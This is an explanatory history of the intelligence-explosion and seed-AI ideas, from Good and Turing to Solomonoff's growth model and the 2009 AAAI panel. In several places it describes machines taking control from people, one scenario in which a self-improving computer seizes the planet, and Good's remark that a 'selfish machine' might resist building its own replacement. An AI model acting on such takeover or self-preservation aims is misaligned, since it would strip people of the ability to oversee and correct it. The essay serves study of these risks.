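# How AI researchers and governments have treated the intelligence explosion scenario

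## What is an intelligence explosion, and what is seed AI?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence that would begin once machines could design machines better than themselves. The British statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, had published the idea by 1959, and its best-known version appeared in his 1965 paper. For roughly the next fifty years, few AI researchers studied the scenario, and no government is known to have planned for it.

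The early period of the subject runs from about 1950 to 2012, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, changed expectations within the field. "Mainstream" researchers are those who held posts in university departments or in corporate and government laboratories, and who published in AI's own journals and conferences. The term describes their position in the field, not their ability. Good was an eminent academic, but as the philosopher David Chalmers noted in *The Singularity* (2010), most of the later discussion took place in internet forums, popular books and workshops organised by an independent body, the Singularity Institute.

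### Good's argument

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most later authors date to 1965, needed only three sentences. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Suppose that people build one.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
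3. So this machine can design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine surpasses its maker in turn, and so it can design something better again.
5. The series goes on, and machines leave human intelligence far behind.

Good jumped from step 3 to step 5. Chalmers supplied the link between them, which is the weakest part of the argument. He also named the levels of intelligence involved. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, which is roughly what most authors mean by human-level AI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. ("Superintelligence" has since replaced Good's "ultraintelligent machine" as the usual word.) Good's reasoning covers only the step from AI+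 to AI++. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define the explosion as a chain of events that begins with human-level AI, and anyone who starts there needs a further reason to think that machines will pass the human level at all. The AI writer J. S. Hall pointed out that if people can build their intellectual equal, that equal can do the same, but this only produces more equals and no explosion in intelligence.

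The argument is conditional, and its merits do not depend on when an ultraintelligent machine is built. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, which suggests that he misjudged the difficulty but does not affect the five steps. The argument also does not settle whether the outcome would benefit people. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers, like many others, ends his quotation of the passage just before that proviso.

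### How fast, and for how long?

The five steps don't specify how long each generation takes or how large each gain is, and the outcome depends heavily on both. Suppose each generation is 10% better than the last on some agreed scale, and the first machine takes two years to produce its successor. Because the gains compound, capability doubles within eight generations (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14) and rises a hundredfold within 49 (1.1^49 ≈ 107).

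| Time per generation | Time to a hundredfold gain | Shape of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Halves each time (2 years, 1 year, 6 months) | Just under 4 years | Without limit as year 4 approaches |
| Shrinks in step with the gain (2 years, 1.82, 1.65) | About 22 years | Without limit as year 22 approaches |
| Stays at 2 years | 98 years | Exponential, about 4.9% a year |
| Grows by 10% each time (2 years, 2.2, 2.42) | About 2,100 years | A straight line |

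The same 10% can produce either an upheaval within one term of government or a slow climb over two thousand years. Most people would call only the cases in the first two rows an explosion.

The top row is Chalmers's own case. He imagines a machine that takes two years of its own subjective time to build a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The next two subjective years then pass in one calendar year, the next two in six months, and so on. A "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985, comes from faster designers building faster processors. Chalmers distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion because either could happen without the other. Physics rules out infinite speed and infinite intelligence, but Chalmers replies that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so a process that stopped at those limits could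 still far surpass us.

The gain stays at 10% in all four rows, but it might shrink instead. Chalmers considers a series in which 10% is followed by 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case the total never gets past about 21% above the starting point, however quickly each generation arrives. If the gains shrink more slowly, as in 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the generation), there is no ceiling, but the hundredth successor is still only about two-thirds better than the original machine.

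So step 4 needs the extra premise that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, and he thinks denying it is the most promising way to oppose the argument. An opponent might hold that intelligence has an upper limit, that returns diminish, or that more intelligent systems are not always better designers.

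Saying that one system is "10% better" than another also requires an agreed scale. Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive sense of how intelligent a system is. Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single thing that anyone could measure, so Chalmers also restates the argument in terms of particular abilities. This version needs one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, since a system that programs better can write a system that programs better still. It also needs a second ability that we care about, such as scientific reasoning, to rise along with the first. Whether it would rise is a separate question for each ability, and Chalmers thinks the case is easier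 to make for doing science than for being happy. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) had already come close to this version. In that paper the "explosion" starts once a machine is good enough to be used to design a better one, and only Good's later paper brought in superiority at every intellectual task.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist and the scenario's most persistent advocate, restated the open question as one about returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much further improvement a given improvement produces. He borrowed the symbol *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to in a pile of uranium. The first man-made chain reaction to sustain itself, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled in intensity every two minutes. It was that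 slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay; without the delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing from analogy, but the example shows why one needs to know both the size of each return and how long it takes to arrive.

He then sketches three positions. If *k* is below one, each further gain requires exponentially more computing, as in many search problems, and self-improvement gradually stops in a "fizzle". If *k* is barely above one, the result is a "combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy and no single system matters much. If *k* is well above one and the delays are short, there is an explosion. He leans toward the third position, partly because human evolution does not seem to have needed exponentially more selection for each real gain in mental ability.

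Some sixty years after Good's paper, the numbers were still uncertain. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue that once AI does all the research, progress speeds up only if doubling the research input more than doubles the output. Each doubling then arrives sooner than the last, as in the top half of the table, and below that threshold each arrives later. For AI software, they cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of cognitive input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so progress could either speed up or slow down. Progress would also face delays, since they say it takes about three months to train a new leading model, many months to bring improved chip technology into production, and years to build a chip factory. They consider any exact speed threshold for an explosion fairly arbitrary. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably"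 follow. His steps make a series of improvements plausible, but they do not show that the improvements would come quickly enough to be called an explosion.

### Recursive self-improvement and seed AI

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or its successor, and the improved system makes the next improvement. Much ordinary progress does not fit this definition. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, contrasts "weakly" and "strongly" self-improving processes. Human culture is weakly self-improving. Knowledge helps people find more knowledge, and the stock has grown exponentially, but human brains have stayed much the same. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains improve whatever produces them. Yudkowsky knew of no example in nature, so he was cautious about predicting how fast such a process would go. Early progress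 might be slower than exponential, because the improver starts out very weak, and later progress might be faster, so the history of human culture is a poor guide to either.

A seed AI is a system designed with this process in mind. In the mailing-list message *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed the term as his own invention and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The 2002 paper describes an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Understanding code is harder than rewriting it. An optimising compiler, which rewrites programs so that they run faster, changes code without any grasp of what the code is for. It applies a fixed set of routines and stops when they find nothing more to change.

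Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to begin close to that level and improve in stages. At first it does no more than a compiler. Then it improves a few of its own parts, but not enough to speed up the project noticeably. Later it does a real share of the work while the programmers still supply nearly all the creativity. After that, it makes the same sorts of improvement as the programmers, but less well. He insisted that this was not a shortcut for getting intelligence out of an unintelligent program, since a system that understands little can improve little. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an entry on the discussion site that grew around Yudkowsky's writing, gives a stricter definition, in which the system rewrites itself "without human intervention" from a minimal start. That definition is easier to ridicule than the one in the paper because it removes the programmers from the outset.

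Seed AI is a kind of design, while human-level AI is a degree of ability. A machine could match people at intellectual work and have no more insight into its own workings than people have into their neurons. Chalmers gives the example of brain emulation, which copies a human brain in software in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Copying the brain more accurately does not make it cleverer, so emulation is not what he calls an "extendible" method, although fast emulated researchers might well find one that is. Chalmers also allows that a seed AI could in principle start far below the human level. He mentions Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine" of 2003, a theoretical design for a self-improving program that nobody had built when Chalmers wrote.

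Ordinary machine learning differs in another way. Programmers choose a learning algorithm, and the system uses it to adjust its internal settings until it performs well on some task. A program that learns chess this way gets better at chess, but not at learning or at designing chess programs. Yudkowsky put such systems on the lowest of his levels, "tool-level AI", and thought their value as a step towards anything more general "highly overrated". But the boundary between these systems and seed AI is less firm than he made it. A system trained by ordinary machine learning might become good at AI research, and it could then help to produce a better successor without understanding its own code. This is the software loop that Davidson and colleagues have in mind. Seed AI is therefore one proposed route to an intelligence explosion, and doubts about seed AI do not necessarily apply to intelligence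 explosions in general.

### Three ideas that share the name "singularity"

Many authors discuss these ideas under the term "technological singularity", which refers more loosely to a break in history that superhuman intelligence would cause. In a 2007 blog post for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky complained that "singularity" had come to cover three separate theses.

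One belongs to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) printed a short statement of his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, build on their own results, so their returns grow exponentially. His usual example is Moore's law, under which each generation of chips comes about two years after the last and carries twice as many components. Kurzweil predicts when human-level AI will arrive by extrapolating such curves. The growth he describes is already under way with human designers and does not require a machine to take over the design work.

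Another comes from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, whose *Technological Singularity* (1993) describes a point at which our old models no longer apply, because minds greater than ours would drive events. AI is only one of his four ways of getting there. The others are computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The strong form of the claim is that the future past that point is wholly unpredictable, because one would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do.

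The third thesis, Good's, describes a feedback loop. It does not imply that progress will be smooth or that the future is completely unpredictable. Yudkowsky observed that moderate versions of the three theses support one another, while the strong versions conflict. For example, extending Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both Vinge, who held that no such forecast is possible, and Good, whose thesis implies that the new designers would break the trend.

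Different evidence counts against each idea. If chips stopped getting faster, Kurzweil's dates would be much less plausible, but a machine designing its successor might still find better algorithms for existing chips. Vinge's strong claim is weakened if we can foresee anything about a superior mind, and we often can. For example, a spectator who cannot guess the next move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can still guess who will win. Being able to predict this has no bearing on whether machines would keep improving their successors. A fourth, related idea is a plain economic speed-up. The economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy staffed by emulated brains and found a doubling time on the order of months, but as Yudkowsky pointed out, no mind in the model is smarter than a human.

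Critics often named one of these ideas but answered another, and advocates contributed to the confusion. Vinge quotes Good's argument at length and builds it into his own. Chalmers uses "singularity" for Good's thesis throughout. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that later authors called Good's intelligence explosion "the Singularity", and they cite Kurzweil and Vinge. A reader who accepted this could reasonably think that a reply to Kurzweil's curves was also a reply to Good.

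## Who described the scenario in the early decades, and who took notice?

Alan Turing described something close to the scenario on British radio some fourteen years before Good's best-known paper. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) supposed that thinking machines were possible and considered the consequences. He said that once machines had begun to think, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, people would have to expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. Turing's machines improve through conversation and long life but don't design their successors, so his account lacks Good's feedback loop. His timeline was also loose. In another BBC talk that year, he thought that the danger, if it came at all, would almost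 certainly come within the next thousand years.

The "heretical" talk aired on *The '51 Society*, a Manchester programme in which a panel discussed each week's guest talk. The regular panellists included the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and Peter Hilton, who had worked with Turing and Newman on wartime codes at Bletchley Park. There seems to be no record of their response.

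We know more about how people reacted to an earlier remark of Turing's. In June 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson lectured against the idea of thinking machines, and Turing told *The Times* that he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and eventually compete on equal terms. A Benedictine monk, Illtyd Trethowan, urged "responsible scientists", in a letter to the paper, to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. An editorial in the *British Medical Journal* suggested that Turing had probably not meant his comment on machine-written sonnets too seriously, and Newman published a soothing note in the same issue. Turing had irritated people, but the quarrel was over whether a machine could think at all. Trethowan, who mentioned Butler and the possible hostility of the machines, came closest to asking what would happen next. As late as 2004 the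 philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, described the passages about machines taking control as "comic-strip stuff".

Histories of the subject also include John von Neumann, usually because of one sentence. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary for a mathematical journal, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Ulam did not make clear which of the two men put it that way, and the sentence does not mention machine intelligence. It comes at the end of a paragraph about whether later generations will still care for abstract science. Oppenheimer (1958), who directed the institute in Princeton where von Neumann had worked, read the obituary and told Ulam in a short letter that he would not change a word, but he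 did not comment on the singularity.

Von Neumann came closer to Good's idea in work on automata that Arthur Burks edited and published in 1966, nine years after von Neumann's death. In it, von Neumann supposed that automata above some critical size could build others more complex and more capable than themselves, and that the process could then become "explosive". This claim is about complexity and need not apply to intelligence, but it does contain the loop that the famous sentence lacks. Ulam noted that illness allowed von Neumann only to begin the theory.

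### Good's warnings and the replies to them

In the 1965 paper, Good gave three references for the intelligence explosion, all to his own work. One was the 1959 report on perceptrons. The earliest was his 1951 review, in a statistical journal, of a book by the computing pioneer Douglas Hartree. By his own account, then, the idea goes back to the year of Turing's broadcast. It may well be older. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat says Good and Turing talked about intelligent machines at Bletchley Park between games of chess and Go.

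Good wrote the 1959 report for IBM, which had asked him to evaluate the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had used to teach a computer to recognise visual patterns. (Barrat dates the request to 1960, a year after the date on the report.) Good wrote that an explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". These remarks take up a few lines on page 17, and no reply to them is known.

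Good's 1962 paper *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* described the idea at greater length, as a series of stages. The first was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and the equivalent of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then advance faster than ever before. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so Good suggested letting it improve itself, for example by growing. He thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves.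 He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He admitted that he might be wrong and that machines might never rise above uninspired work, but he thought such a limit was unlikely.

The essay appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection of "partly-baked ideas" that Good himself edited, so he didn't have to persuade an outside editor of its merits. Another of the book's editors added a signed note in square brackets, objecting that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. His example, psychical research, is dated, but the objection is serious, because a faster designer doesn't help much if the problems themselves take a long time to solve. The next item in the book is by Oliver Selfridge, another early AI researcher, who also wrote about automation. He proposed paying the unemployed so well that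 people would give up half their pay to have a job. The two pieces show the range of what an AI pioneer of 1962 might worry about in print, and Selfridge's worry was the one that economists and politicians already shared.

Good also presented the argument to AI researchers in person. His 1965 paper grew out of talks at a conference in Los Angeles in October 1962 and in the artificial intelligence sessions of an engineers' meeting in January 1963. In the paper, Good gave two examples of people who had missed the point. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden, another computer pioneer, had said on British television that a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily in the usual way. A speaker at the engineers' meeting said much the same. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but replied that anyone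 who could build one could probably have an ultraintelligent one for about twice the price. He took Bowden's remark as proof that "highly intelligent people can overlook the 'intelligence explosion'". That seems fair, because Bowden had treated human-level AI as the final result and overlooked that it could lead to more intelligent machines.

Readers who opened the published paper for its main subject could easily have missed this. The section on ultraintelligent machines and their value fills about four of the paper's just over fifty pages. Most of the rest sets out a theory of how groups of neurons store memories and meanings, with an appendix on probability. Virginia Tech, where Good spent his later career, reissued the paper as a technical report in which his text came to three pages.

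Good called it "curious" that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction, where novelists continued to make it. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about the risks of AI lists D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* for 1966. In the novel, the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one of the machines improves itself until it can take control of the planet. The plot resembles Good's summit conference of 1962, but without the optimism. The film industry also took notice. Stanley Kubrick consulted Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968).

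In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and repeated that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive within a few decades. He seems to have had the early 1990s in mind. He stressed the dangers as well as the promise, and suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers. He also mentioned a scheme for "press-button peace", based on computerised cooperation between states.

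The paper came out in the first volume of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, which presumably had few readers among AI researchers. It was briefly famous because Good had let slip some details of his secret wartime work with Turing. Nobody is known to have taken up the proposed association. Apparently, no article cited the paper for what it said about machine superintelligence until Muehlhauser and Salamon's in 2012, forty-two years after it was published.

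### Self-improving programs in the AI laboratories

Good was a statistician, but some of the people building AI already had the same idea. Minsky, who had helped found the field and MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in *Scientific American* in 1966 that once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". He expected that as a machine improved itself and its model of itself, people would start to see in it what they call consciousness, intuition and intelligence. The magazine had far more readers than anything Good wrote. Minsky's later research was on how minds represent knowledge and how many simple processes can add up to thought. He did not study the rapid process he had predicted, including how fast it might run and what people should do about it.

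Some of the founders did work on self-improvement. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) mentions two attempts. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to get their General Problem Solver, one of the first AI programs, to improve its own methods, and failed. Douglas Lenat had some success in other areas with Eurisko, a program that searched for useful rules of thumb, but could not get it to find good ones for its own use. He was still optimistic and was continuing the work. Researchers thus treated self-improvement as an engineering problem, and found it hard, but they did not take up the question of its consequences. Nearly twenty years after Minsky's forecast, nobody had produced the "genuine capacity" with which his process was supposed to start.

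Hans Moravec thought progress was slow because computers were far less powerful than the human brain. He was working on computer vision at Stanford when he wrote the first version of an essay on this. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, estimated the size of the gap. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. He estimated that the visual cortex is deep enough for about a thousand layers of simple processing, and that the eye takes in about ten images a second. From this he calculated that human vision carries out some 10,000 simple operations a second, each on a whole image of a million points. The PDP-10, then the standard computer for AI research, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. Moravec acknowledged that a flexible computer could skip some of the work, and lowered his estimate of the gap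 to a factor of about 100,000.

He believed that engineers could close a million-fold gap in ten years, and that human equivalence might follow in the next decade. With enough computing power, researchers could run crude programs that are impractical on slow machines. These programs would help with programming and mathematics, and the gains would improve the systems that had produced them. The intermediate results would be "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement". This picture is much less tidy than Good's, because no single machine has to pass the human level before the feedback starts, and people stay involved for most of the process. Eventually, intelligent machines would take over from biological evolution.

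Moravec's ten-year forecast was as wrong as Good's forecast of 1978, but Moravec is the clearest case of an established researcher who stated the idea and kept pursuing it. He built robots at Carnegie Mellon University for the rest of his career and wrote two books about machines that would succeed humanity. His 1976 essay was published in 1979 in *Analog*, a science fiction magazine.

Ray Solomonoff, who spent the summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, developed the scenario further than any of the others. His five-page 1985 paper lists seven milestones.

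| Milestone | What it is | When Solomonoff expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth workshop | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, much more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and absorb it | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
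| E | Problem solving near the human level in the machine's own fields | A few years after C and D |
| F | Capacity near that of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | Capacity many times that of the community | About 11 years after F |

If "a few years" means three, the more likely figures put the last milestone between 2016 and 2044. A separate calculation from hardware prices gave a narrower answer. Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that the price halved every four years. The price of ten thousand such machines, which he used to represent all the world's creative computer scientists, would then fall from $100 billion in 1985 to about $100 million in 2025. With another $10 million spent each year, the explosive phase would end about eleven years later, in 2036.

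Those eleven years come from two equations. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, with both set to 1 at the start. Let *R* be the yearly spending on machine researchers, on a scale where *R* = 1 buys, in one year at the starting price, as much capacity as the whole human community has. Then:

- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*, so the community grows with the money spent and with what the money buys.
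- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*, so computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, which makes *x* double every four years if the community stays the same size.

Together, they give d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*. Because growth depends on the square of *c*, the community becomes infinitely large within a finite time, whatever the budget. This takes about four and a half years with *R* = 1, about 11 with *R* = 0.1 (the case in the hardware calculation), and about 21 and a half with *R* = 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes it take less than five times as long, so on this model a government or company could do little to slow growth by spending less.

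Solomonoff knew that an infinity usually means the equations have broken down. He claimed only that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years, and compared the result to people receiving relativity, aircraft, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year. The weak point is the second equation, which assumes that doubling the number of researchers always makes computing improve twice as fast, however many there already are and however much they have already found. Chalmers later identified this sort of premise as the best target for an opponent. Solomonoff's only evidence for it was the record of past hardware, and he called his trust in technologies not yet discovered "a faith".

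Twenty years after Good's paper, Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, had turned its central idea into a mathematical model. Yet Solomonoff's paper cites only four works, by Lenat and a co-author, by Simon and his colleagues, by Minsky and by Solomonoff himself, and none by Good. It appeared in a special issue of *Human Systems Management* on AI and had little visible effect until Chalmers credited Solomonoff with the "speed explosion" in 2010. Solomonoff continued to work on general methods of learning and problem solving, his own candidate for milestone B, from a small research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts. These writers knew of one another, and some were friends, but each started more or less from scratch, so it is hard to see a research tradition in their work.

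### Vinge's paper for NASA

Vernor Vinge did more than anyone before him to connect these texts. He wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. In it he quoted Ulam's sentence and Good's argument, and used Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power. He thought von Neumann had ordinary technological progress in mind. Good, he wrote, had caught the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, among them that an ultraintelligent machine would be no more a tool of humankind than people are the tools of rabbits.

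Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The critic Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. His forecast was better than Good's in one respect, because it included a date after which he would have to admit he was wrong.

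Vinge's paper also describes a discussion among people who worked on AI. In August 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation, which built highly parallel computers, held a workshop on "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". By Vinge's account, the participants broadly agreed that a mind does not need a biological brain, but they disagreed about how far hardware was from matching one. Most accepted Moravec's view that it would take ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than most people suppose, so that computers might be short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge accepted that if this second minority was right, there might never be a singularity, because hardware progress would level off when designs became too complicated for people to handle. He did not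 report any debate about what would happen once machines caught up with the brain.

NASA printed Vinge's paper in the proceedings, and *Whole Earth Review*, a general magazine with roots in the counterculture, ran a slightly changed version that winter. The website of Moravec's robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon also hosted a copy. The paper's slot at a NASA symposium on future technology is the closest thing to official notice in these decades, but nothing suggests that the agency acted on it. The readers who responded were mostly on the internet.

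### Mailing lists, an institute and a conference

The Extropians were a loose group of technological optimists who formed around *Extropy*, a magazine that the philosopher Max More co-founded in California in 1988. They believed that science could remove most human limits, including ageing and death, and from the early 1990s they argued about it on an email list, where superhuman AI was a regular topic. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a written debate on Vinge's singularity for the group's online magazine. The commenters included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen, and Vinge wrote a reply. This may be the earliest case in which several people criticised the scenario at length and the author answered them, as is routine for academic claims. It happened more than thirty years after Good's paper and outside any academic journal.

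Good had opened his 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In 1998, a society of computer engineers gave him an award, and he wrote in a short third-person biography for the occasion that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Almost nobody heard about this change of mind. No one read the biography out at the ceremony, and Barrat came across it after Good's death in 2009, when Good's former assistant gave him a copy. She had needed some time to recall that Good had changed his mind.

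Yudkowsky had been posting on the Extropian list since his teens. In July 2000, when he was 20, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. In a sense this was the association that Good had asked for in 1970, but its original purpose was nearly the opposite of his. The founders meant to build a seed AI soon. Yudkowsky then thought that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out for itself what was right, so he favored speed and saw little need to design the machine's aims.

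He gave up this view over the next few years. In his book-length *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he already treated a machine's goals as something its builders had to get right, and he later described his earlier attitude as a serious mistake. The institute also shifted from trying to bring about an intelligence explosion to working out how anyone could survive one. It never produced a seed AI, and Flare, an early project to write a programming language for one, came to nothing. The institute had no university backing and published mostly on its own website. Yudkowsky's long 2002 paper on seed AI was not printed until 2007, when it appeared in a volume on "artificial general intelligence", a label that a small group of researchers had adopted to distinguish human-level AI from the narrower work of the mainstream.

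The Singularity Summits did more for the idea's standing. The institute held the first at Stanford University in May 2006, with Ray Kurzweil as the main attraction, and more than a thousand people came. The other speakers included the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, one of the sceptics on the programme, and Sebastian Thrun, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory. In 2007 the speakers included Rodney Brooks of MIT, one of the world's best-known roboticists, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Several of the guests plainly disagreed with the organisers, but established researchers were now answering the argument in public, in front of its advocates.

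Academic publishers began to take an interest at about the same time. In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom co-edited and that included a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky. The following year Norvig and Stuart Russell of Berkeley published the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. In a section on ethics and risk near the end, they quoted Good's 1965 passage, including the proviso about the machine being docile.

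## What did AI researchers say when they were asked as a group?

The field's main learned society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), gave its opinion of the intelligence explosion in 2009. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then its president, had set up a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. This seems to be the only time in the early period that an official body of AI researchers reported a view of the scenario.

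### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

AAAI lists 25 panel members, most of them prominent computer scientists. They included Sebastian Thrun, who had spoken at the first Singularity Summit, Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden. The panel's terms of reference cite Good on the intelligence explosion and Vinge on the singularity. The organisers seem to have expected the panel to find that the subject was partly a matter of public anxiety, since its task was to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures".

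The members talked by email and telephone for several months, and 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. In their interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) say they liked the association with the 1975 meeting but the two cases were very different. The biologists had suddenly learned to modify genes and had recently halted some of their own research. AI had progressed gradually, at a pace AI scientists openly called somewhat disappointing.

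Three subgroups did the work. One, on ethical and legal issues, discussed who is liable when an autonomous system does costly damage, and how people might respond to machines that imitate emotion. Another, on shorter-term challenges, recommended research on privacy, on cooperation between people and machines, and on how criminals or hostile governments might use AI in malware. AAAI's list of subgroups doesn't include one on shorter-term challenges, but it does include one on "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". The interim report contains no timing estimates.

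The subgroup on "Pace, Concerns, Control", chaired by the machine learning theorist David McAllester, covered the intelligence explosion. Its members reviewed earlier writing on the idea, which the report describes as the possibility that computers will one day begin to design computers more intelligent than themselves. They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, about a "coming singularity" and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale.

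It is hard to tell what the sceptics doubted, because the report describes the start of Good's process but not its speed. A sceptical panelist could have thought that machines would never design better machines, that they would do so slowly, or that the process was a century away and not worth discussing. These views have very different consequences.

The subgroup also recommended that researchers tell people about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", share the reasons why scientists felt comfortable, and turn attention back to shorter-term problems that someone could act on. The interim report doesn't give those reasons. It observes that the public, novelists and futurists tend to dwell on radical outcomes, and that progress in AI had been slow. The first observation is about the people who hold the view and has no bearing on whether it is true. The second is relevant to when an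 explosion might start, but much less so to what would happen afterwards.

Some panelists recommended research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds of accelerating intelligence. The report adds that technical work would probably improve understanding of how likely and how risky such events are. This fits awkwardly with the advice on outreach, because the panel was in a weak position to assure the public that the event was unlikely if nobody had yet defined it properly. Horvitz and Selman described their report as interim and said a final one would follow, but AAAI's page for the study still offers only that report, the slides of a conference briefing and a link to a newspaper article.

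Someone who had followed the debate later asked McAllester, who chaired the subgroup that produced the sceptical verdict, whether the panel had made any progress in sharing its reasons. McAllester replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades. He added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen." Horvitz told a radio interviewer that there had been a mix of views and that he had mixed feelings himself. The report has no vote count, so "overall" could mean nearly everyone or a modest majority.

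Two members of the panel, Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith, have since backed a very different recommendation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, argues that governments should make preparing for an intelligence explosion an urgent priority. Two people out of 25 can't overturn a collective judgement, and the evidence had changed a great deal in seventeen years. Still, new evidence could change the minds of at least some of the panel's doubters.

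### Polls before 2016

A panel reflects the views of the people its chairs invited. Polls can include more people, and a few researchers had tried them long before.

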